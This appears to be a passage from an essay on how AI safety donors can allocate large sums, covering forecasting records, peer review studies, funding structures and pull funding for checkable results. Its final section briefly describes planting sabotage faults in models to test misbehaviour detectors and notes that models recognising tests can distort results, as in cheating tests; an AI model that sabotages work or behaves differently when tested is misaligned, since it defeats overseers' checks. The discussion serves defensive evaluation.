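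Even the modest advantage over guessing is uncertain. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have scored unclear cases in their own favour. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting to see whether to renew the grant. If those had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25, no better than predicting 50% every time. Nobody had checked whether they were that bad, though there is no particular reason to think so.

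GiveWell has found a similar pattern even in global health, where data are far better. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* covers 660 of its forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's researchers slightly overestimated the chance of events they considered likely and slightly underestimated the chance of those they considered unlikely. They and their grantees also often expected work to finish sooner than it did. Some forecasts couldn't be scored on time because they concerned GiveWell's own future analyses, which were late.

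Most of the predictions that Prieto quotes are about outputs, such as hiring, or the funder's own later opinion, such as whether it will want to renew the grant. A grantmaker could get all of these right and still be wrong about whether the work makes AI safer. In the forecasting tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long term. So a good forecasting record is evidence that a grantmaker knows the grantee well, but little evidence that the theory of change is correct.

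### One outsider's review of 23 grants

Another way to test grantmakers' judgement is to look back at what their grantees did. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) does this for two rounds of small grants from a fund that supports work on long-term risks, including AI. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. The fund had picked them through a mixture of independent votes and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019) and had published some of its reasons, so Sempere could compare the results with the fund's expectations.

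| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants with a clear verdict, six did better than expected and six did worse, which is roughly what one would hope to see from grantmakers with realistic expectations. Another six grants, which account for more than a third of the money, had unclear results. If all six failed, twice as many grants did worse than expected as did better.

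Sempere worked mostly from quick internet searches and at first took a lack of search results as a sign of failure. After following up on some of the grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere's two published examples show how much the verdicts depend on which result is chosen. He judged a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, the AI safety YouTuber, more successful than expected because Miles's average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he noted that the defining question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, and he couldn't tell whether they had. He judged a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying largely on its organiser's own account.

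Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. Under hits-based giving, his verdicts don't show whether it does, because they count every success equally. One of the six grants that exceeded expectations might be worth more than the other 22 grants together. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which is a more useful finding. Coefficient Giving likewise says that past performance predicts future results, although it relies partly on its own opinion of both.

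### Do expert reviewers agree?

Scientists have much more data on grant decisions than AI donors do, because public research funders ask several experts to score each application. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimates the *reliability* of a single review, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance.

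The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so most of the variation in individual scores was not due to differences between the applications. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

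Specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This is perhaps because specialists notice problems on which informed people differ, or because they get the hardest applications. Most disagreement came from how individual reviewers responded to particular applications, rather than from some reviewers being harsher overall. Correcting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. In-depth reviews reduced it by about 6%, which suggests that spending more time helps a little.

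A low reliability score can overstate how much reviewers disagree when applications are of similar quality, because there are few differences to detect. For example, one of the four funders had both the lowest reliability and the smallest disagreements in absolute terms. Reviewers in some other programmes also agree more closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research scheme, found close agreement even before reviewers met to discuss their scores.

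Reviewers seem to agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81–82% of the time, but agreed on the top-scoring ones only 33–35% of the time. The researchers set a high threshold for funding, so two reviewers whose opinions of an excellent application differed only slightly could disagree on whether to fund it.

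### Can expert reviewers predict results?

Reviewers could agree with each other and still choose the wrong applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had scored in the top 20%. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in later productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores would identify the more cited one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH might as well choose at random within the top group.

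Li and Agha had analysed the same data a year earlier and reached a conclusion more favourable to reviewers. Their study, whose abstract is reprinted in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, covered more than 130,000 funded grants, including many with scores too low to win funding today. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The two findings are compatible if reviewers can separate strong proposals from middling ones but can't rank the strong ones.

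Both analyses probably understate what reviewers know. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) points out that researchers observe results only for the minority of applications that are funded. The few applications funded despite worse scores are not typical of others with those scores. The NIH also negotiates changes with applicants after the review, so the funded project may be better than the one the reviewers criticised. Citations are also only a proxy for good science.

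### What carries over to AI safety

A noisy judge can still be much better than none. Suppose a funder has 50 applications and enough money for ten, and relies on one reviewer whose scores have a reliability of 0.25. If the reliable part of the score reflects real quality, the chosen ten will beat the average application by about half as much as the ten best would. With four independent reviewers, the figure would be about three quarters.

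Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence of good judgement in AI safety than in medicine. In medicine, later experiments regularly prove people wrong, and reviewers can learn from this. AI safety grantmakers get little such correction, and many belong to the same community, read the same essays and know the same applicants. If they share a mistaken view about which research matters, their scores will agree closely and all be wrong. Adding more reviewers from the same community would then raise the measured reliability of their scores without improving the decisions.

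Grantmakers also have some advantages over the Norwegian reviewers. They can spend weeks on a proposal, interview the applicant, call references and suggest changes, and they often know the applicant's earlier work, so their judgements may well be more consistent. A funder could test this by having two grantmakers separately investigate and score the same 50 applications, then comparing their scores.

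Experts are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, and this is probably the finding that transfers best to AI safety. As funding for the field grows, which it is doing quickly, their judgement may become more useful, provided that funders remain willing to reject applicants. A funder with little money has to choose among excellent applicants, which reviewers do badly. With a larger budget it can fund all of them, and the hard decisions then concern applicants near the minimum standard, where reviewers' opinions are more informative.

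None of these studies tested whether reviewers can spot harmful work. If a grant speeds up a dangerous technology, a grantmaker who is better at finding talented people will do more damage.

### Making judgement easier to check

Hits are too rare to provide much feedback, but a funder can also judge its grantmakers by their predictions. Open Philanthropy's write-ups contained between three and eight predictions each, so 100 write-ups would provide at least 300 predictions to check. The predictions would be more informative if some concerned outcomes. For a grant to build a test for deceptive AI agents, a grantmaker might give a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 a large developer will run the test on a new model before releasing it, and a 15% chance that a developer would run a comparable test without the grant.

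Someone other than the grantmaker should score the predictions. Hiding the predictions from the people who approve the grant until they have decided would also help, because a grantmaker who wants a project approved has an incentive to sound confident. GiveWell has gone further and posted some of its forecasts on the public platform Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments.

Funders can also record dissent with little effort, by having each person involved write down a score and their main reason for doubt before any discussion. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that a single panel score hides how much its members disagreed, and that agreement after a discussion may reflect deference to authority. The record matters more at a funder like Coefficient Giving, which doesn't require consensus and often defers to the person who knows a cause best. A few years later, the funder can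 check whether the sceptics were right. If 70% of uncontested grants met their goals and 50% of contested ones did, about 90 grants of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

Reviews work best when the funder sets their date at the time of the grant. Open Philanthropy normally scored predictions when a grant came up for renewal, so many remained unscored. If staff instead choose when to look back, they will tend to review the successes. A funder could review 30 randomly selected grants each year, along with ten rejected applications, because under hits-based giving its worst mistake may be turning down a large success or reaching it too late. Tuna has expressed regret about one such delay. Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data.

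Outside reviewers can correct for some of the loyalty and shared assumptions within a small field, especially if at least one of them doubts the funder's basic strategy. They need better access than Sempere had, including the original write-up, the predictions, the dissents and permission to call the grantee. Reviewing 40 grants at two days each and an assumed $1,000 a day would cost $80,000, less than 1/4,000 of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026.

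Publishing the results is harder. Sempere showed his verdicts on individual grants to some of the fund's members but did not publish them, because a public failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and because some of his verdicts might be wrong. A funder can avoid most of that harm by publishing totals without names, as he did. The totals should include the number of grants the reviewer could find out almost nothing about.

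## How can large sums be allocated by judgement?

Better record-keeping can improve one grantmaker's judgement. A donor with billions to give must also decide how many people should choose the grants, and how much each may spend without anyone else's approval. The table compares five arrangements, all of them forms of push funding (payment in advance).

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main information | How errors come to light | Running cost |
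|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | A specialist and one approver | Private talks, past grants | Renewals, internal reviews | Expert staff |
| S-process | Several recommenders, then the donor | Applications, group discussion | Disagreement among recommenders | Six to eight months a round, plus software |
| Regranting | One person with a budget | Personal knowledge | Comments from the public, if grants are public | Low |
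| Independent allocators | Many separate funds | Each fund's speciality | Comparison between funds | Possibly thousands of staff |
| General managers | One leader per problem | Whatever the leader can find out | Progress towards a stated result | A well-paid team for a decade or more |

### A central team

At Coefficient Giving, specialists investigate proposals in their own field. In 2026 the organisation shortened these investigations and removed steps from the approval process, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Grants have also become larger. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

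Requiring fewer approvals doesn't necessarily let many more mistakes through. Suppose investigators propose 100 grants, ten of which are mistakes, and each approver spots 40% of the mistakes. One approver would let six through. Three approvers with independent opinions would let through about two, but three who share the same assumptions would mostly spot the same four. Colleagues in a small field probably share many assumptions, so Coefficient Giving may have lost little by dropping approval steps, and each investigator can now handle more grants.

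A second opinion matters most for the largest grants. The $160 million for Resolution is about 16% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also encourage strong grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and higher salaries. An investigator who has helped to shape an ambitious plan will find it hard to reject, so someone who took no part in shaping it should decide whether to fund it.

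A central team can see what a whole field lacks, but its blind spots also affect the whole field. An applicant who needs $20 million and fails to convince Coefficient Giving has few alternatives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round, for example, came to about $34 million.

#### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring grantmakers helps with the shortage of staff time. To find people for the projects, it has launched a public call for founders. *Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. Coefficient Giving is looking for people to start such institutions by recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch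 days with other organisations.

Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders now work at the leading AI companies. The gain from recruiting one is the value of the new organisation minus the value of the work the founder would otherwise have done. The value of that other work could be large for a senior member of a company's safety team and small, or even negative, for someone who was making models more powerful.

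The bounty needs a careful definition of success. If scouts are paid when a founder receives a grant, they will look for people who impress Coefficient Giving, including some who would have applied anyway. Withholding half the bounty for two years, until an outside reviewer has looked at the new organisation, would give scouts a reason to care about what happens after the grant.

### The S-process

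Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund turns several people's opinions into grants with an algorithm. It calls the method the *S-process*, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender enters a *marginal value function* for each applicant, stating how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding.
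2. The algorithm gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, it allocates some of a recommender's money to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most.
3. The recommenders see the simulated grants, vote on what to discuss, and revise their numbers until the last meeting ends.
4. The donor decides how far to defer to each recommender and may adjust the final amounts.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $40,000 to allocate between two applicants, a research lab and a training programme. Ana thinks the first dollar to the lab does 8 units of good, and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $80,000. Ben thinks the lab is worthless. Both think the first dollar to the training programme does 6 units of good, with the value falling in the same way to zero at $120,000. They allocate $10,000 at a time.

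| Round | Ana's value for the lab | Ana's value for training | Ana funds | Ben's value for training | Ben funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Lab | 6.0 | Training |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | Lab | 5.5 | Training |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Lab | 5.0 | Training |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Lab | 4.5 | Training |

Each applicant gets $40,000. If the algorithm had averaged the two recommenders' values before dividing the money, the lab would have received $20,000 and the training programme $60,000. If every grant had needed both recommenders' consent, the lab would have got nothing.

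The fund says it designed the system to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This suits hits-based giving, because the best long shots may appeal to only one person, but it suits potentially harmful projects much less well. If Ben thought the lab's work would do 8 units of harm per dollar instead of no good, the result in the table would be the same. He could try to change Ana's mind, or ask the fund to mark the published grant with an asterisk to show that a recommender disendorses it. In 2025, a $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio carried two asterisks.

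Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate how much they can use. A recommender who stops funding the lab when the next dollar is worth 4 units would stop at $40,000 on the line above. If the lab persuades her that it could use $160,000 before further money became worthless, she would stop at $80,000, even though she values the first dollar the same as before.

#### What happened in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round with published results had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists what each track gave to 88 applicants. Only nine applicants received money from all three tracks, and 33 from just one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track.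 Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, got $504,000 of its $516,000 from the freedom track.

Those figures overstate how strongly the recommenders disagree. Once one recommender has funded an applicant, the others place less value on giving it another dollar, so they may give it nothing even if they admire it. The original value functions would be a better measure of disagreement, and the fund could publish them without names. In 2025 the fund made one concession to consensus by adding a simulated recommender that used the average of everybody's functions. That recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

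The amount each recommender directed depended heavily on Tallinn's trust in them. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to give away $2–4 million each. Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly eight times as much as the $1.8 million directed by the same number of fairness recommenders. A donor can also overrule the process. In 2023 the recommenders' numbers worked out to $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

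#### A price for speed

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for some applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore lets a group of trusted individuals approve *speculation grants*, and most recipients get the money within a month. The fund later considers the same applicants in the full round, so it has two judgements of each.

In 2025 the fund had already paid about $6.7 million in speculation grants to applicants that were later recommended in the full round. Of this, $0.59 million, or 9%, was above the recommended amounts. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had been awarded $433,911 early, but its recommended amount was $289,000. The true excess is larger, because the calculation leaves out applicants that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation. Publishing the amount given to those applicants would help other donors judge how much quick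 decisions overspend, at least compared with slower ones.

The S-process also needs software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* advertised for an engineer to maintain it at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, about 1% of the money in the 2025 round. A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, offers similar technology to any donor for 5% of the grants, of which evaluators get 2%. The fee on $34 million would be $1.7 million. Donors can see the applications and almost all the assessments before committing money, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost.

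Splitting the cost addresses a weakness of separate funders. Lightcone Commons explains that an investor wants to be first into a good project because early shares are cheap, whereas a donor wants to be last because someone else may pay. But the evaluators' 2% depends on how much money donors let them direct, which rewards them for being persuasive. Donors would have to check for themselves whether the persuasive evaluators were also right.

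### Regranting

With regranting, a donor gives a budget to someone else, who decides alone where it goes. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, as a platform where everything is public, regrantors decide independently, and grants can go out in days. Regranting costs little to run because it needs no committee. It also uses knowledge that a central team would take weeks to collect. For example, a researcher may already know that a younger colleague does excellent work and needs $30,000 by the end of the month.

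Letting many people make grants on their own makes it more likely that somebody will fund a good project, but also that somebody will fund a bad one. Suppose ten regrantors each consider two proposals. One is valuable, and each regrantor has a 30% chance of recognising this. The other is harmful, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good project.

| Rule | Chance that the good project gets money | Chance that the harmful one does |
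|---|---|---|
| Any one regrantor may fund it | 97% | 65% |
| Two must agree | 85% | 26% |

The 65% is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which anyone in a group can act alone, so the most overoptimistic member decides for everybody. Requiring a second signature helps a great deal here. The delay is worthwhile for work on dangerous capabilities but not for translating a textbook, which can hardly do harm. A platform could therefore require a second signature only for kinds of work with a serious chance of backfiring.

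Manifund's openness is another safeguard, because readers can object to a grant in public. But people in a small field may not want to criticise someone they could end up working for, and readers often lack the private information that led to the grant. Openness is probably better at exposing conflicts of interest than bad research ideas.

### Many funds, on the model of venture capital

In her essay on the new AI fortunes, Ransohoff argues that donors should spread their money among many independent funds with different specialities and beliefs, instead of building one enormous foundation. Pension funds and endowments spread their money among venture capital firms in the same way.

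Some small allocators of this kind already exist. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with decisions within eight weeks. EA Funds has set up a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. The new fund takes over from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 per grant.

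Independent funds protect the field against a shared mistake. If one funder supports a single research strategy with a 50% chance of being sound, there is a 50% chance that all the money is wasted. If ten funds split the same money equally among ten strategies with the same odds, and the strategies succeed or fail independently, the chance that none is sound is about 0.1%. The expected amount spent on sound strategies is the same in both cases, but the second is far better if one sound strategy is enough. This advantage depends on the funds disagreeing. Ten allocators who trained at the same organisation and ask the same advisers might add administrative work but little protection.

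#### Where the comparison fails

Investors in venture capital can slowly learn which managers are good. In *KFF's Kaiser Family Foundation CIO on their $700 million venture capital edge*, a foundation's investment chief says that a manager's past returns predict future returns better in venture capital than in other kinds of investment. Managers who do badly struggle to raise another fund.

Even with those data, luck is hard to separate from skill. Capital Allocators' *Ed Grefenstette and Sean Warrington*, an interview about the venture market, points out that investors could hardly tell the two apart while every company's value was rising. Once prices had fallen, they could see which managers had overpaid during the boom and how those managers treated founders who had to sell new shares at a lower price.

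AI safety donors have nothing equivalent to that fall in prices. If a company sells shares at a valuation of $10 million and, two years later, at $40 million, the second group of investors is risking its own money on the belief that the company is worth four times as much. If the company then goes public or a rival buys it, everyone learns whether those investors were right.

When a charity raises $1 million and, two years later, $4 million, the second donor has also formed an opinion, but loses nothing personally if it is wrong and may have relied on the first donor's reputation. No later sale shows whether the donors were right. A charity's growing budget is therefore weak evidence that its first funder chose well, and an allocator could build an impressive record by picking charities that appeal to other donors.

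A venture capital fund also can't lose more than it invests, so one investment that returns a hundredfold can make up for 90 $1 million investments that lose everything, if it was the same size. An AI safety grant can do harm well beyond its cost, and the allocator would not have to pay for that harm.

Donors could still copy parts of the model. They could give each new allocator a small budget for a fixed period, then have an outside reviewer compare randomly chosen grants from all the funds without knowing which fund made them. Opinions about individual grants are a much weaker test than prices, but the random selection would stop allocators from choosing which of their grants donors look at.

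#### Would it take 5,000 people?

Ransohoff also estimates how many people it would take to give away the new money. At $1 million a grant, giving away $50 billion a year means 50,000 grants. At venture capital's ratio of staff to investments, that would take about 5,000 people, or one for every ten grants a year. The estimate covers all causes, not just AI safety.

The answer depends almost entirely on the size of the grants:

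| Average grant | Grants needed for $50 billion | Staff at ten grants each |
|---|---|---|
| $43,000 (Long-Term Future Fund's average) | about 1.2 million | about 117,000 |
| $1 million (Ransohoff's assumption) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| $20 million | 2,500 | 250 |
| $160 million (Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution) | about 310 | about 31 |

The difficulty is finding 5,000 people who can tell good work from bad, because experienced reviewers often disagree and nobody can quickly check who was right. Their salaries would be affordable. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would total $1.25 billion a year, or 2.5% of the money, which is half the percentage Lightcone Commons charges.

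Larger grants reduce the number of grantmakers needed, but not the number of people needed to do the work. At $250,000 per worker, $50 billion would employ 200,000 people. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) put spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which at the same rate would employ a few thousand people at most. Some of the extra money can go to computing power, since large experiments are expensive, but people still have to design them.

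One shortcut is to start with those who already do the work. One reader of Ransohoff's essay feared that the billions would "walk straight past the people already doing the job". Another, who had tried to raise money from effective altruists for a nonprofit outside their movement, thought existing organisations mainly lacked people who could pitch them to the new donors. If that is right, good projects seem scarce partly because donors haven't been introduced to them, and allocators with contacts outside the usual circles would be especially valuable.

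### One manager for each problem

Ransohoff's second proposal would let the person responsible for the result choose the grants. In *There should be ‘general managers’ for more of the world’s important problems*, she observes that many organisations work on part of a problem while nobody takes responsibility for solving all of it. She would appoint a *general manager*, a founder-like leader who is accountable for one defined outcome and free to use any method to reach it, including research, lobbying or grants to others.

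Her best example is D. A. Henderson, who took over the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox in 1966. When mass vaccination wasn't working, he switched to finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them. He demanded up-to-date figures from the field and sometimes bypassed governments. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Another of her examples, Evan Wolfson, founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win same-sex couples the right to marry in every American state. The Supreme Court granted that right in 2015.

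Ransohoff thinks such people are rare in charities partly because donors restrict what they can do. She asks funders to pay for the whole problem, provide enough money, allow real autonomy, offer competitive salaries and stay for a very long time. Lewis Bollard has a similar role at Coefficient Giving, where he has led the farm animal programme since 2015. He has directed more than $400 million in grants and co-founded a group of donors who together supply over 90% of the world's funding against factory farming.

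A general manager has wide discretion, so the main safeguard is that outsiders can check the result. Anyone could count smallpox cases or read a state's marriage law. Ransohoff's list of problems that need a manager also includes halving existential risk, which nobody could check in this way.

Smallpox was also a different kind of problem, because a vaccine had existed for about 170 years and the world lacked strategy and coordination. Much of AI safety doesn't yet have an equivalent of the vaccine. A general manager is therefore better suited to tasks whose methods people already understand. One manager might be responsible for getting every large developer to admit independent testers before a release, and another for getting them all to meet a particular standard of protection against theft. Outsiders could check both results, though neither would prove that the world was safer.

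In *Working on vs. Solving*, Gamick describes a related difficulty in her job at Convergent Research, which sets up research organisations. She is trying to build a new kind of institution for science, and no number could show that she had finished. Much field-building also lacks such a measure. Putting it under a manager with a numerical target would bring back the problem of Goodhart's law, and the manager would have far more power than an ordinary grantee to raise the number.

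Ransohoff's examples are mostly successes or projects still under way, so, like Warren Weaver's record at the Rockefeller Foundation, they provide little evidence of how often such leaders fail. The long commitment she recommends would help a manager like Henderson, but it would also keep an unsuccessful one in place. A funder could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start on a few findings that would end the funding, such as three years in which no new developer admits testers.

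### Spend now, or learn to choose first?

All these arrangements improve with practice, which takes time, and donors who expect powerful AI soon may not want to wait. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI work thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. One team there plans specifically for that case, while the others plan for a range of dates. Organisations also need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than the same sum in two years.

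A donor could wait two years to build a better way of choosing grants, but each year there is some chance that AI will arrive and make the money useless for safety.

| Annual chance that it becomes too late | Chance that the money is still useful after two years | Improvement in grants needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 11% |
| 15% | 72% | 38% |
| 30% | 49% | 104% |

Better selection might produce gains of the size in the first two rows. In the earlier example, using four reviewers instead of one raised the share of the possible gain achieved from about half to three quarters. If the best ten applicants are worth three times the average, that change raises the value of the chosen grants from 2 to 2.5 times the average, a 25% improvement. This would justify a two-year wait only if the annual chance of being too late were below about 11%.

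#### Growing fortunes

A donor whose AI shares are rising may be able to give more by waiting. Other donors' shares are rising too, and if they also give more, each extra dollar will do less good. Suppose annual funding for AI safety grows from $1 billion to $5 billion in four years, and the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to that funding. A dollar will then do a fifth as much good as it does now, so the donor's shares would have to grow by about 50% a year for waiting to do as much good as giving now.

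An older model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also concluded that donors should probably spend more immediately. But in all its results, the heaviest spending began only after the most likely date for human-level AI to arrive, and one reader wondered whether this counted against the model.

Donors' fortunes can also shrink. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of money to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the money now depends partly on their price. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who finance much of the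 field, are also heavily exposed to AI.

At 10%, such a crash would cost donors an expected 8% of their money. This is a reason to sell shares, which a donor can do without giving the proceeds away in a hurry. The greater danger is to charities that hire staff on the strength of a pledge and then have to dismiss them. (Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable in a world where AI had stalled.)

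#### What money can't buy quickly

The main argument for patience is that the field is short of people. According to *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, many parts of AI safety depend more on a good founder or good researchers than on funding. Suppose the field employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each, for a total of $200 million. If donors double the budget but attract only 100 more people, they pay existing staff much more, and each additional researcher costs $2 million. Higher salaries may still be worthwhile if they bring in exceptional people from AI companies, but the increase in spending would greatly overstate the increase in work.

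Large sums can also make a mistake hard to reverse. If a funder spends $500 million on an unsound research method, universities will hire people who use it, training programmes will teach it, and within a few years those people will be reviewing grant proposals. Their approval of the method will then look like independent support for the funder's decision. A $500,000 mistake has few such effects, and another funder can easily correct it.

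Money might also buy more research if it is spent later. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why philanthropic spending on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If AI systems can do trustworthy safety research by then, the shortage of human researchers will matter less. A donor who saves money for this is betting that there will be time to spend it, that computing power will be affordable, and that people will be able to check the work.

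#### Evidence that would settle it

Some of this disagreement concerns when powerful AI will arrive, which no funder can find out by studying grants. But funders could collect evidence on whether the field can use more money well:

- **Marginal grants.** Reviewers could score a mixture of the weakest grants from 2025 and 2026 without knowing the year. If the 2026 grants are about as good, despite the nearly threefold increase in funding, there is room to spend more.
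- **Unspent money.** If grantees that received large increases have spent most of the money on schedule and filled their posts with people they wanted, that favours speed. Large balances and long vacancies favour waiting.
- **Salaries.** If pay rises much faster than the number of people in the field, new money is mostly raising the price of existing work.
- **Agreement.** If separately chosen teams of grantmakers pick mostly different applicants from the same pool, some of them are choosing badly or the pool contains many applicants of similar quality. An outside review of both teams' grants could help to tell which.

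Some of the organisations reporting a shortage of founders, researchers and grantmakers want to spend more, so they have little reason to invent one. The reports make it doubtful that AI safety could use tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two. They do not justify withholding money from strong applicants or putting off hiring and training more grantmakers, who will need a few years of experience before the largest sums arrive. Donors can also commit money for several years and release it in stages, so that a charity can hire now and the funder can stop if early results are poor.

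## Where can payment be tied to results?

Releasing a grant in stages ties some of the money to results. Pull funding ties all of it, because the donor pays nothing until somebody delivers. Its supporters think AI safety donors give up on measurement too early, because donors can pay for particular results that anyone can check, even if they have no unit for measuring progress across the whole field.

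The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, put the general case to the new AI donors in August 2026. It listed promises worth $10–12 billion that donors could make now, from about $12 million for sensors that detect unsafe drinking water to at least $4.7 billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine. Nothing on the list concerns AI safety. (The post's author directs the group that designed the list and is looking for donors.)

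CGD recommends pull funding when a donor knows what it needs but not who can best supply it. For AI safety, that comes down to four conditions:

1. The donor can specify the result in advance.
2. Somebody can check cheaply whether a supplier has delivered it.
3. The result is hard to fake.
4. The result is worth having even if the donor's wider theory of change is wrong.

The last condition matters because the donor owes the full sum on delivery, even if the result later turns out not to reduce the risk from AI.

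### Five things a donor might buy

| Result | Can the donor specify it? | Is it cheap to check? | Is it hard to fake? | Is it useful anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a good specification | Yes |
| Defences for critical infrastructure | Yes, site by site | Moderately | Fairly | Yes |
| Devices for verifying AI agreements | Components only | No | Uncertain | Yes, against thieves |
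| Tools that detect misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Only for a while | Partly |
| A general solution to alignment | No | No | No | A false one could do harm |

Software with a machine-checked proof comes closest to the verified tonne. The donor picks a program and a property it must have. For example, the program might decode incoming messages at a hospital, and the property might be that no message can make it write outside its own memory. The supplier delivers the program with a proof, and a checking program confirms every step. The donor doesn't have to trust the supplier or know whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

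The specification is the weak point, because a program that rejects every message has the required property. The contract must therefore require the program to accept valid messages at a useful speed. It should also list the assumptions the proof may use, since otherwise a supplier could assume the conclusion. The program would be useful even if nobody attacked a hospital with AI, because human attackers exploit the same flaws.

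For infrastructure, a donor could pay suppliers a fixed sum for each water utility that withstands a ten-day attempt by professional testers to reach its pump controls. Testers cost more than a proof checker. Suppliers would start with utilities that were already nearly secure, so the donor should choose the utilities before inviting bids. It should also hold back part of the payment until the utility passes a surprise test a year later, because attackers' tools keep improving.

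Payment is harder to tie to results when the goal is to verify an agreement about AI. Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither will reveal its secrets. One component might be a sealed device that records how heavily a chip has been used and shows whether anyone has opened the device. A donor could pay only if a hostile team tries for 90 days to alter the record undetected and fails, but that is limited evidence that the device is secure. If the device has a flaw and each team has a 30% chance of finding it, three independent teams will all miss it 34% of the time, and eight teams 6% of the time. An intelligence agency would try harder than any of them. Pull funding can still buy good components, which data centres could use to guard against theft even if no treaty is signed.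 It can't buy a system that both governments trust, because their trust depends partly on politics.

To test tools that detect misbehaviour, testers could train 50 models and secretly give 25 of them a fault, such as a tendency to sabotage one customer's code. Each entrant's tool would then have to identify the 25. The contract must limit false alarms, because a tool that flagged every model would find them all. A tool with a perfect score could still miss as many as 11% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. It may also detect traces of the testers' training method and miss faults that arise in other ways. Models that recognise a test can distort the result, as they do in tests of cheating. A developer who trusted a high-scoring tool that missed real faults could be worse off than one with no tool. A few hundred thousand dollars a year seems reasonable for a recurring contest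 with new kinds of fault in each round, but a very large prize for a single score does not.

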